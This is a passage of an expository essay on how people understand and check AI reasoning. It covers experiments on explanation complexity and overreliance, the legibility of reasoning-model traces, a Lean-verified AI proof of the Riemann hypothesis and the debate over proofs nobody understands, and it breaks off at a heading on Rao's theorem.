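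The researchers recruited 900 people and analysed the 367 who did well enough on practice questions. Some rule sets were longer, some introduced new concepts (combinations of conditions that other rules then used), and some repeated the same conditions in more places. New concepts added about 20 seconds to the time people took to answer correctly, and extra length added about 10. Repetition added a few seconds at most, and its effect was not statistically significant.

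Participants took about 8 to 13 seconds longer when a rule set defined a concept on its own line and then referred to it by name than when it spelled out the conditions wherever they applied. Mathematicians and programmers usually name intermediate results. This may help them because they use each name many times, whereas the participants met a new alien, with new rules, in every question.

None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told people to put accuracy first and speed second, and they think this is why the extra difficulty showed up as time. They had also excluded people who failed the practice questions, who were probably the most likely to get lost. So the experiment shows how intricacy slows people who are able and willing to follow the explanation, whereas many readers outside a laboratory would stop.

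Reasoning traces are also hard to follow for reasons other than their number of steps. In interviews for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people diagnosing errors in traces complained that the traces were long and repetitive. They also lost track of how premises led to conclusions when the model corrected itself, branched off or jumped abruptly. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), participants found algorithmically generated, verifiably correct traces the easiest to follow, then summaries and after-the-fact explanations of DeepSeek-R1's traces, and then the R1 traces themselves. A model can thus reach its answer by sound steps and still produce a trace that is harder to read than the problem requires, because the trace includes everything the model tried along the way.

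### When checking is worth the effort

A reader who skips an explanation is not necessarily lazy. Suppose that an answer has probability p of being wrong, that acting on a wrong answer would cost L, and that checking costs c. If a check always finds the error in time, it is worth doing when

p × L > c

If an answer has a 5% chance of being wrong and a mistake would cost £200, the expected loss from accepting it without reading the explanation is 0.05 × £200, or £10. That justifies spending £2.50 worth of the reader's time on the explanation, but not £15 worth. A shorter or clearer explanation could therefore make reading it worthwhile, even if the answer stayed the same.

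Intricacy also makes a check less likely to find an error. If the reader would find only a share d of the errors, the benefit falls to d × p × L. A check that costs £2.50 is still worthwhile for a reader who would find half of them, because the gain is £5 on average, but not for one who would find a fifth, because the average gain is then only £2.

Checking can also do harm, since readers sometimes report errors in correct reasoning, as they did in the study by Lim and colleagues. If f is the share of right answers that the reader would wrongly reject and M is the cost of each such rejection, the rule becomes

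d × p × L − f × (1 − p) × M > c

With d at one half, f at 10% and M at £40, the left side is £5 − £3.80, or £1.20. The check costs £2.50, so it is no longer worthwhile. All these figures are invented, and in practice p is the hardest to know. A reader who trusts the model too much will set p too low and check too little.

The calculation also changes when many people rely on the same answer. If 1,000 people would each lose £200 from an error that has a 5% chance of occurring, the expected loss is £10,000 in total but only £10 each, so no single reader has reason to spend £15 on a check. It makes sense for one competent person to check the reasoning and tell the others.

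### Mazes with easy and hard explanations

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested whether people behave as if they weigh effort against benefit in this way. Earlier experiments had often found that people accept an AI's wrong answers just as readily when it explains them. The researchers proposed that people in those experiments had no reason to check the explanations, because checking was about as much work as doing the task. A competing account is that explanations simply make people trust the AI.

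Participants had to decide which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot tests. In some conditions the AI also showed its path through the maze. When its suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully could see the mistake. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of the AI's wrong suggestions that people accepted.

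In the first study, with 340 people, a highlighted path reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, on a grid of 50 by 50, but made no clear difference in small or medium ones. The explanation saved people a great deal of effort in the largest mazes because tracing a highlighted line is much easier than solving a maze of that size.

The second study is the most relevant to intricate reasoning. The AI wrote the path out as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right, up", instead of highlighting it. The list had the same content as the highlighted line, and each step was trivial, but the reader had to keep their place in the list and in the maze at once. People accepted more wrong suggestions with the written directions than with the highlighted path, in both medium and large mazes. They accepted about as many as people who had no explanation.

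This could mean that people chose not to follow the directions, or that they tried and got lost. In a fourth study, 114 people could earn a bonus of either 1 cent or 50 cents for each maze they got right, and they accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was larger. This supports the first reading, because extra money would not have helped if they had been unable to check. In a fifth study, people also put a higher financial value on explanations that were easier to understand.

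Vasconcelos and colleagues also ran a small exploratory study in which the AI's path turned blue after it crossed a wall. The 15 people who saw this accepted none of the wrong suggestions. They conclude that people rarely agree with an AI when they know it is wrong, though 15 people is too few to show that overreliance would stay at zero.

The groups that saw written and highlighted paths were recruited at different times and may have differed in other ways, which weakens the comparison. Mazes are also unusual in that anyone can recognise a step through a wall as a mistake, whereas a reader of a medical or legal argument may not recognise a bad step even after finding it.

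### Checking the answer instead of the reasoning

Fok and Weld (2023, *In Search of Verifiability*) argue more generally that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the answer. For a single decision, they say, it hardly matters whether the explanation is faithful. A highlighted path is useful because it proves that the exit is reachable, however the AI found the path. They compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, whose solutions seem very hard to find but are quick to check.

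A faithful explanation may not make an answer easier to verify. Fok and Weld give the example of a large linear model, whose weights show how it reached a decision but are no practical help in verifying it. Conversely, people often reach an answer by intuition and then construct an argument for it, which can prove the answer right even though they didn't use it to get there.

The researchers support their theory with a table of 29 tasks from earlier studies. By their classification, the explanations allowed verification in only five tasks, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, the pair did not do better. In the remaining three they did, but they did equally well when the person saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. This pattern fits the theory well, but the researchers classified the tasks after they knew the results, and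 whether an explanation allows verification is a matter of judgement.

The potential gain is large. Take the earlier example of an AI that is right 90% of the time and a person who is right 80% of the time. Suppose that an explanation lets the person recognise every right answer, and that they solve the rest alone. If A is the AI's accuracy and H is the person's, the pair's accuracy is

A + (1 − A)H

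which is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8, or 98%. This assumes that the person does as well on the problems that defeat the AI as on any others, and they probably would not.

Checking an explanation can often confirm an answer but not rule it out. If the AI's path through a maze crosses a wall, that path is invalid, but there may still be a legal route to the same exit. How much a path proves also depends on the question. If the task is to find the nearest of three exits, a path to one of them proves little, and Fok and Weld predict that the reader would need to see the shortest path to each.

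This suggests looking for an easy way to test the answer before trying to follow an intricate but sound explanation. A person can check the solution to an equation by substituting it back in, without reading the derivation. The test shows that this answer is right, but not whether the model will be right next time or whether it used a method that fails on other problems. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations can help with those questions and limit their argument to individual decisions.

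### Longer explanations and higher trust

Most language model answers come with neither a highlighted path nor a quick test. Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, studied how people use reasoning traces in that situation. They asked 559 people to solve ten logic problems in the style of the LSAT (the American law school admission test) with help from an AI chatbot. One group saw only the chatbot's answers. The second saw a full reasoning trace and then had to press a button to reveal the answer. The third saw a short summary of the reasoning with the answer.

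| | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 187 | 183 | 189 |
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Problems they thought they had solved | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Average overestimate | 1.74 | 2.44 | 1.96 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |
| How interesting and exciting it was to use (−3 to 3) | 0.73 | 1.32 | 1.31 |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 43.9 | 45.2 | 45.6 |

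People who saw full traces solved significantly fewer problems than either of the other groups, but thought they had done just as well. Summaries made no significant difference to the number of problems solved. Both full traces and summaries raised trust. Reported workload did not differ significantly between the groups, which is odd if people were reading the full traces closely.

People judged their own performance poorly, with a correlation of only about 0.1 between their estimated and actual scores in every group. On individual problems, they were only about 5 to 7 points more confident, on a 100-point scale, when they were right than when they were wrong. Those who said they planned and monitored their thinking while working with the AI overestimated their scores slightly more than others did. Overestimation was more strongly associated with enjoying the chatbot than with trusting it.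 The researchers suggest that fluent reasoning makes the interaction feel successful, and that people take this feeling as a sign of their own competence.

Participants' comments suggest how they used the reasoning. In the full-trace group, 35% relied mainly on the chatbot for answers and 31% let it guide them through the problem. Another 21% worked out their own answer first and compared it with the chatbot's. About 10% found the trace a burden, and one of them asked the chatbot to "dumb it down". Among participants shown summaries, 28% relied mainly on the chatbot and 29% compared its reasoning with their own.

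The result for full traces is hard to interpret because the groups differed in more than length. The full traces came from gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, while the other two groups saw output from GPT-5. The researchers chose problems on which both models scored five out of ten, but the models may have made different mistakes, or one may have written more persuasively. The full-trace group also saw the reasoning before the answer. The cleanest comparison is between summaries and answers alone, since both came from GPT-5. Adding the summaries raised trust by about a fifth of a point and left performance unchanged.

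The chatbot was also wrong on half the problems, so much of the reasoning people read was presumably flawed. Because the score combines two mistakes, accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one, it is unclear from the score whether the full traces led people to reject good advice or accept bad advice.

Fernandes and colleagues present their result as evidence against the cost-benefit account, which they read as predicting that effortful explanations reduce overreliance. But Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted the opposite, that people rely too much when an explanation is hard to parse, so their account would predict poor performance with long traces. The incentives also fit this account, because participants expected a bonus for guessing their own score correctly but nothing extra for solving more problems, and so had little financial reason to work through a long trace.

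### Accepting sound advice unread, and rejecting it

Intricate reasoning could lead readers to trust an answer too much or too little. They might give up on the explanation and accept the answer anyway, or take their own confusion as a sign that the answer is wrong.

There is good evidence that people accept advice without reading the explanation. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) included an attention test inside an explanation. After participants failed it, the researchers looked at how long people had taken over each decision and concluded that the vast majority had not read every explanation in detail. This did not obviously hurt them. People chose correctly 65.5% of the time before seeing the AI's suggestion and 72.3% after. Final decisions made in under two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those that took more than 20 seconds. The slow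 decisions may have been the harder ones, but many people could evidently do the task at a glance.

That study shows that people skip explanations, but not that intricacy makes them do it. The written directions in the maze experiment are better evidence that it does, because they had the same content as the highlighted path and were only harder to follow. They also show why accepting sound advice unread is a problem, since a reader who does so gets the right answer this time but will accept a path that goes through a wall just as readily.

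Whether accepting advice without following the reasoning is an error depends on the standard. Many researchers call reliance appropriate when a person accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones. Fok and Weld object that nobody can apply this standard until the outcome is known. They imagine two loan applications with identical details, where one borrower repays and the other defaults. The AI gives the same advice on both, but following it counts as appropriate in only one case. They prefer to ask whether the person relied on whichever party was more likely to be right. By that standard, someone who is right 60% of the time should skip the reasoning and accept the advice of an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. Doing so is not a mistake even if the advice turns out to be wrong.

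The evidence that intricacy makes people reject sound advice is much weaker. Fok and Weld argue, without data, that a person may reject a right answer because its explanation is wrong, but that is a response to flawed reasoning. False alarms on correct traces show that people sometimes see errors where there are none, but not that intricacy is the cause. The false-trust experiment by Palod and colleagues suggests the opposite, since people accepted more of the right answers when they saw the full reasoning trace than when they saw only the answer.

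Those participants were judging exam problems that most of them could not solve, and they may have taken a long trace as a sign of competence. Experts might react differently, because they have more reason to suspect an argument in their own field that they cannot follow. A direct test would give people the same sound argument in an easy and a difficult form, as the maze experiment did with paths, and count how often they rejected each. The maze experiment focused on wrong suggestions, so its results do not answer this question.

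### Whether stronger models are harder to follow

If more capable models reason in ways that are harder to follow, checking their reasoning will take more effort as people come to rely on them more. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* provides some evidence on whether their reasoning is harder to follow, by using weaker models as readers. The researchers collected 84,396 traces from 12 open-weight models on competition maths, graduate-level science and LSAT problems. They gave the opening of each trace to a much smaller model and had it finish the problem, then repeated this with longer and longer portions. A trace scored higher the more often the small model reached the right answer, averaged over all these starting points.

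According to the abstract, traces from the best-performing and the most efficient models helped the weaker models least. The results for individual models are more mixed, as a selection of the 12 shows.

| Model | Accuracy | Rank for helping weaker models (1 = most) | Rank for length (1 = shortest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9 | 5 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 | 10 |
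| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 | 11 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 | 2 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 | 12 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 7 | 1 |

The most accurate model ranked 11th in helpfulness, while the third most accurate ranked first and one of middling accuracy ranked last. Across all the results, accuracy and helpfulness were weakly negatively correlated (−0.39). Length had a stronger correlation with helpfulness (0.68). Models that wrote longer traces generally helped the weaker models more, probably because a concise trace leaves out steps that only a weak model needs.

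The researchers also asked small models to judge whether complete traces were correct. On maths problems, traces that had scored well on the first test were easier to judge. On science questions, this did not hold after controlling for length, probably because the small models lacked the necessary facts. GPT-OSS-120B's maths traces were particularly difficult to judge. The judges were scored on a combined measure of how many faulty traces they caught and how many of the traces they flagged were actually faulty. They scored 0.83 when another model had planted the errors and 0.47 when the errors were GPT-OSS-120B's own. For DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 0.90 and 0.85. The models' own errors came from different sets of problems, so part of this gap may reflect how hard those problems were.

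People might well rank the traces differently because, unlike small models, they get bored and have other uses for their time. Kimi-K2-Thinking's traces helped small models most, but they were also among the longest and most repetitive, and people complained about both traits in *When the Chain Breaks*. The small-model study acknowledges that legibility for people may differ from legibility for models. It also leaves out the leading commercial models, because their developers release only summaries of their reasoning. The results therefore provide little evidence about the most capable systems, where legibility matters most.

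Models may also stop writing readable text altogether. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Jose had a language model score how hard traces were to read. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4.30 on difficult science questions, and some of its traces became gibberish.

Another researcher later reran the DeepSeek-R1 test with Jose's code, but used a different company to host the model. The average score fell to about 2.3. No trace scored above 5, whereas about a fifth of the original ones had scored 7 or more. The model also got 29% of the questions wrong instead of 40%. The most likely explanation is that the first host had set up the model badly, and that this caused much of the gibberish.

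Jose found the rerun convincing. He conceded that some of the paper's claims lacked good evidence, and that he should have tested whether each host was running the models properly. He still defends the finding that models get some use from illegible reasoning. In one experiment, he generated 100 traces for each of 100 questions and found very little overall relationship between how legible a trace was and whether its answer was right. He also thinks his results for the Qwen models depend less on the host, but is not confident of this.

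The rerun also gives some evidence about whether the gibberish was useful. On the questions where the original traces were least legible, 78% of the original answers were wrong, compared with 48% in the rerun. The other researcher took this as evidence that the gibberish was not helping. Jose replied that illegible reasoning could help a model and still be worse than the legible reasoning it might have done instead. The other researcher agreed, having meant only that the gibberish gave the model no advantage over legible reasoning. The rerun does not test whether the gibberish was better than no further reasoning, because it compares two versions of the model rather than the same version with and without the illegible text.

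Jose also mentioned feedback that the grader had marked down some reasoning that was legible but hard to follow, though he thought this was a smaller problem than the hosting. It is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know whether stronger models are becoming less legible, because stronger models take on harder problems. A grader that marks down difficult reasoning as unreadable would show a decline in legibility even if every sentence remained clear.

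## Proofs that machines have checked and people do not understand

Mathematics has the most extreme cases of sound reasoning that people cannot follow. A computer can confirm that a proof is sound before anyone understands it, so a puzzled reader can rule out a flaw in the reasoning and attribute the difficulty to the proof's complexity.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It concerns the zeta function ζ, which takes one complex number and returns another:

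if ζ(s) = 0 and s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is ½

The zeros of this function determine how prime numbers are spread out. Yates (2026) explains in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that the hypothesis implies the primes never deviate too far from their expected average pattern.

Alpöge released about 17 million lines of code instead of publishing a paper. The code is in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical arguments so precisely that a computer can check them. It is probably more Lean than people have ever written by hand, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The next day, the communities that maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, announced in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that they had "full confidence" in the proof and looked forward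 to work that would explain its new ideas. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

Many reports wrongly give the length of the proof as 250,000 pages. Alpöge said in his announcement that he wasn't posting a written version because it ran to more than that. A few days later he said the figure was a joke, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. He had decided he couldn't produce anything readable, so he had let the proof get as long as possible, and he guessed that most of it was unnecessary. Landymore puts the real length at 60,000 pages but gives no source. The size of the Lean code is better established, because anyone can download it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*,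 counted 175,187 files.

### What a proof checker establishes

In a formal proof, every step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps by a fixed rule of logic. Lean's kernel, the part of the program that checks proofs, rejects a proof if any step breaks a rule. It applies the same rules whatever the proof is about.

Eight days before Alpöge's release, Buzzard's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) set out questions to ask before believing a proof that an AI system has written in Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities answered all four for the Riemann hypothesis:

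1. Does the formal statement match what mathematicians mean? Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and got the same output.
3. Does the code prove that statement, or only something similar? Two independent programs compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with the one in Mathlib and found that they were the same.
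4. Could the proof exploit a bug in Lean? Several checkers by different people, in different programming languages, accepted it. Two of these checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, as long as standard set theory is sound.

The last question matters because Lean has had a bug of this kind. Rubinstein ran his own tests on university computers. One test used a second, independently written kernel to check the 1,484,729 definitions and results that the main theorems depend on, and it found no errors.

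The first question is the only one that needs human judgement. Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This mistake would do no harm, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy to prove is more dangerous. *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* (DeDeo and Duede, 2026) describes an early attempt to formalise a famous theorem about primes, in which no number satisfied the definition of "prime". The computer accepted the proof even though the theorem applied to no numbers.

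The statement of the Riemann hypothesis is short enough for a number theorist to read and check, even though the proof is not. Other theorems have statements that are much harder to check. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most irregular groups on the list, so a reader could be certain that the proof is valid and still be unsure exactly what it proves.

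A successful check of the code also doesn't show that the written argument accompanying it is valid. DeDeo and Duede illustrate this with a faulty proof that there is no largest prime. The proof assumes that N is the largest prime, multiplies together all the numbers up to N, adds 1, and concludes that the result must be prime because no number from 2 to N divides it. That inference is invalid. If N is 5, the result is 121, which is not divisible by 2, 3, 4 or 5 but equals 11 × 11. Lean has correct proofs that there is no largest prime, but they don't make this one valid. DeDeo and Duede therefore hold that a formal proof can support a written one only if the formal statement adequately represents the theorem and the formal steps track the written steps.

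Lean code can differ from the paper it accompanies in the theorem it states or in the proof it gives. In October 2026, OpenAI released roughly 290 results with Lean code. Buzzard found that for about 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen show that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the written proof. Alpöge released no written proof, so no such mismatch could arise.

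### A record of the argument, not of the search

The Lean files include every step of the argument for the Riemann hypothesis, from the axioms to the conclusion, but they do not record the computation by which Claude found that argument. A faithful explanation of Claude would have to describe that computation, and someone could read all 17 million lines without learning how the model came up with them. The case therefore shows how little people can understand of a sound argument, but it is not an example of a faithful explanation that people failed to understand.

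Alpöge describes a little of the search in his announcement, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge thought of combining two techniques he had seen work in a simpler setting, and he found a comparable situation in which to try them. Claude then got further than he had. At one point the proof needed a chain of constructions called theta lifts, and Claude suggested a chain of length √X for a sum of length X. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians. A proof has to show that such a choice works, but not what led anyone to make it.

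Human proofs also leave out the search that led to them, but the mathematicians who wrote them can usually describe it when asked. A model's later description of its search may be no more reliable than Claude's account of carrying the 1 when adding. Anthropic's report on another project, a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, includes passages of Claude's reasoning alongside figures for the 13 million lines of code. Those passages are closer to an explanation of the model than the code is, but a proof checker cannot test whether they are faithful.

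### Whether a proof has to be intelligible

Philosophers were arguing about proofs that nobody can read long before Lean existed. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ, using a computer to work through far more cases than a person could check. In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that a proof should be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through all of it and see that it is right. Nobody could survey the computer's part of this proof, so anyone who accepted the theorem was relying partly on an experiment, which was running a program on a machine they believed to be reliable. Tymoczko concluded that this changed what mathematicians meant by a proof.

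He compared the computer to an imaginary Martian genius called Simon. Simon has proved so many theorems that other Martian mathematicians come to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof, even when they can't check it.

Most mathematicians accepted the four-colour theorem anyway. But the same problem arose in 1998, when Thomas Hales announced a computer-assisted proof of Kepler's conjecture about the densest way to stack spheres. According to Riehl's *A new paradigm for mathematical proof?*, 12 referees spent four years on it and reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct, but could not check all the computer calculations. Both theorems now have formal proofs, as Hales (2026) notes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*.

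After Alpöge's announcement, two philosophers of mathematics renewed the objection in a stronger form. The argument of De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, runs roughly as follows:

1. A proof gives people a reason to believe a theorem that does not depend on anyone's word, because in principle each of them can check it alone.
2. To play this role, a proof has to be intelligible, so that a person can grasp it, and shareable, so that mathematicians can pass its ideas on to each other.
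3. A computer can check a formal proof without anyone grasping its ideas.
4. Nobody has grasped the ideas in the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis.
5. This proof therefore lacks something that a proof ought to have.

Tymoczko worried mainly that nobody could check the proof. De Toffoli and Duede accept that a machine can check a proof but ask whether that is enough.

One reply is that people can check the Riemann proof themselves. *When science communicators spread misinformation* (sunshowers, 2026) made this reply to an astrophysicist who had joked that nobody could check a proof of 250,000 pages. Rubinstein has published his test scripts so that others can repeat the tests, though this takes a powerful computer. Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory on the Fermat proof, which is somewhat shorter, and Anthropic lent him one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. But the first premise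 only requires that people can check a proof in principle.

De Toffoli and Duede could answer that someone who runs a proof checker is trusting a program, much as the Martians trust Simon. The comparison is weaker than it was in 1979. People can read a proof checker's code, write another checker from scratch and compare the results, whereas nobody can look inside Simon. Mathematicians also take a great deal on trust from each other. De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge that mathematicians rely on colleagues for tools from outside their own fields, and that published proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes.

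The second premise was true when people were the only proof checkers, because they had to understand a proof to check it. Lean's purpose, as sunshowers puts it, is to separate whether a result is valid from whether anyone understands it. A proof that people can understand may also be wrong. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, a colleague of the mathematician Alessandro Masullo posted Masullo's own attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 940-page draft written without AI. Within hours, readers using AI models had reported problems. According to McBurnett, about ninety people and their AI agents then translated the draft into Lean and found 293 false statements, along with a crucial step that was equivalent to the hypothesis itself. The code that nobody could read was therefore better evidence of whether the hypothesis is true than Masullo's draft was.

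The argument therefore fails as an account of certainty. It is much stronger as an account of what else mathematicians want from a proof, and many people who like formal proofs agree with it there. Paulson, who has spent years formalising mathematics, wrote in *The concept of proof within the context of machine mathematics* (2023) that if computers ever found truly deep proofs, people would have to insist on intelligible justifications. Weatherall and Wolfson, in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, argue that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to have value as a source of knowledge. Bessis, in *The fall of the theorem economy*, quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston, who held that mathematics produces "clarity and understanding" and that theorems by themselves are not the point.

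The remaining disagreement is partly about the word "proof". Both sides can agree that the Riemann hypothesis is true, that the Lean files establish it, and that on 20 November nobody could explain why it holds. The fourth premise may also soon stop being true.

### Digesting the proof

Terence Tao argued in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, a summer 2026 lecture that McBurnett quotes, that mathematicians should put less emphasis on being the first to prove something and more on "proof digestion". By this he means explaining, refereeing and publishing proofs, as well as canonicalisation, in which a result gets "its right proof rather than its first proof". He considers canonicalisation the most valuable part of the process. Tao expects proofs to become abundant, whereas journals and prizes developed when proofs were scarce.

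Tao treats digestion as a matter of degree. Torres reports that Tao ranked three AI-assisted results of 20 November from most to least digested: a readable proof about fluids, a readable but incomplete proof, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that existed only in Lean.

People began trying to understand the proof almost immediately. By 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic had used Claude to cut the code from 17 million lines to about 300,000. Jimmie Adriazola produced a 73-page account that lists the steps it takes on trust, and Bartosz Naskręcki built an interactive map of the proof with links to the code. Rubinstein had Claude and two other AI systems write a guide, which reached 265 pages within two days of the announcement. The guide is readable but far from complete. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen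 further assumptions, none of which it fully proves. Readers still have to rely on the Lean code for those.

AI systems wrote much of this material, and Tao calls their record at explaining mathematics "decidedly mixed". They tend to explain trivial points at length and interesting ones only briefly, so a reader may follow every sentence and still miss the idea that makes the proof work.

### Intricate subjects and intricate presentations

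Another AI result became easier to follow much sooner. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was, roughly, the conjecture that no algorithm can solve 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, in much less than exponential time. In October 2026, OpenAI's models refuted it, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). So much of the original proof's difficulty must have come from how it was written.

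An explanation can be intricate because its subject is intricate, or because its first presentation is longer and more tangled than the subject requires. A better writer can fix the presentation, but an intricate subject stays hard unless someone finds a new way to think about it.

The Riemann proof seems to be intricate in both ways. Cutting the code by a factor of nearly 60 in five days shows that most of the original was unnecessary, as Alpöge had guessed. At ten seconds a line, reading 17 million lines would take about 24 years of full-time work, and reading 300,000 would take about five months. But Torres cites a number theorist's comment that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Few readers know all of that background, and they would still need it to understand the shorter version. Torres also cites Scott Aaronson's view that extracting the ideas will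 take years.

The length of a Lean file is a poor guide to either kind of intricacy. Some of the length comes from writing the proof in Lean. In DeDeo and Duede's example, a theorem known as the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, the written proof has 17 numbered theorems and lemmas, and the formal version has at least 910 declarations. Some of the length is also waste. Hales mentions a formal proof about packing spheres in 24 dimensions that people cut from about 500,000 lines to 200,000. A very long file can also record an argument that specialists already understand. Anthropic's 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem follow a written exposition from 1995, as Buzzard explains in *FLT* (2026).

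Models may also write proofs in ways that make them harder to read. According to remarks quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), even experts found most of the papers OpenAI released in October hard to read, but a reader who asked Claude for a clearer version of one of them got it. Bessis quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt as saying that the main ideas in an earlier set of AI proofs were often impossible to pick out. Litt says people tend to invent new terms and objects as they work on a problem, while the models "usually just plow ahead". *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compared AI and human proofs of propositions from Euclid's *Elements* and found that the two were more likely to diverge on propositions with more complex proofs. Euclid's geometry is far from current research, but if the pattern holds there, AI proofs will be least familiar to readers when the mathematics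 is complex and they most need help.

It is easier to show that a presentation is too intricate than to show that the subject itself is, because one simpler proof is enough to show that the original was needlessly hard. If nobody finds one, there may be none, or people may not have looked hard enough. The Exponential Time Hypothesis may also have been an unusually favourable case, because refuting it only takes one fast algorithm and an argument that it works, whereas the Riemann hypothesis is a claim about infinitely many zeros.

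### Where the trust comes from

Someone who believes the Riemann hypothesis because of Alpöge's proof does not have to trust Claude, Alpöge or Anthropic. Williams writes that the proof could be wrong only if all the programs that checked it have unnoticed bugs. The reader also has to trust that Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis matches what mathematicians mean by it, but that statement is short and experts had vetted it before the proof existed. Checking intricate reasoning takes so much work that many readers give up, but here computers do almost all of it.

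Most reasoning by AI models has no such checker. A proof checker needs an exact statement of the claim to be proved and starting assumptions that everyone accepts. A doctor who asks a model whether to admit a patient has neither. The relevant facts are uncertain, and a good medical argument makes its conclusion more likely without guaranteeing it.

Even when someone can state a claim exactly, it may be the wrong claim to prove. A computer could have confirmed that the asthma rule was true of the pneumonia records, but the hospital needed to know whether asthmatic patients would be safe at home. *Prove2Me* (2026) raises the same problem in mathematics, where experts can usually tell whether a statement is the right one by reading a few definitions. In medicine or lending, deciding what the model should have to show may be the hardest part.

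Computers can still check parts of a model's everyday reasoning, such as its arithmetic or whether its code passes a set of tests, and people can trust those parts without following them. For the other steps, a reader who can't follow the reasoning or test the answer directly has to rely on someone who can.

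## Whether an explanation can be both short and accurate

A reader who can't follow a model's reasoning will usually want a shorter explanation, but shortening an explanation may make it less accurate. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) describes a choice between faithful explanations that nobody can use and friendly stories with little connection to what the model did. There is an argument that this choice is unavoidable:

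1. People can follow only short explanations.
2. A complex model has no short description that is accurate for every input.
3. Therefore, any explanation of a complex model that people can follow is inaccurate for some inputs.

The argument assumes that an explanation has to describe the whole model.

### Counting short descriptions

Suppose a model answers yes or no based on ten statements about a person, each either true or false. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations, and the model gives an answer for each. Since each answer can be yes or no, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible models.

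Now suppose that the reader can manage a description of at most 200 bits, which is about 25 characters of ordinary text. The number of descriptions of this length or shorter is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2²⁰⁰ = 2²⁰¹ − 1

Each description can fit only one model exactly, whatever language the writer and reader agree on. So fewer than 2²⁰¹ of the 2¹⁰²⁴ models can have an exact description this short, which is fewer than one in 2⁸²³, a 248-digit number.

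Allowing some mistakes does not help much. A description that may be wrong for up to a fifth of the combinations fits many more models, but still fewer than 2⁷⁴⁰. All the short descriptions together cover fewer than 2⁹⁴¹ models, or less than one in every 2⁸³ possible models. So for almost every possible model, even the best short description gets more than a fifth of the answers wrong.

However, almost all of these models are random tables of answers that nobody would want to build. The 19-character explanation "Yes if fact 3 holds" exactly describes one of the models that isn't random. Whether the second premise is true of real models depends on how much they resemble random tables.

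### Rao's theorem

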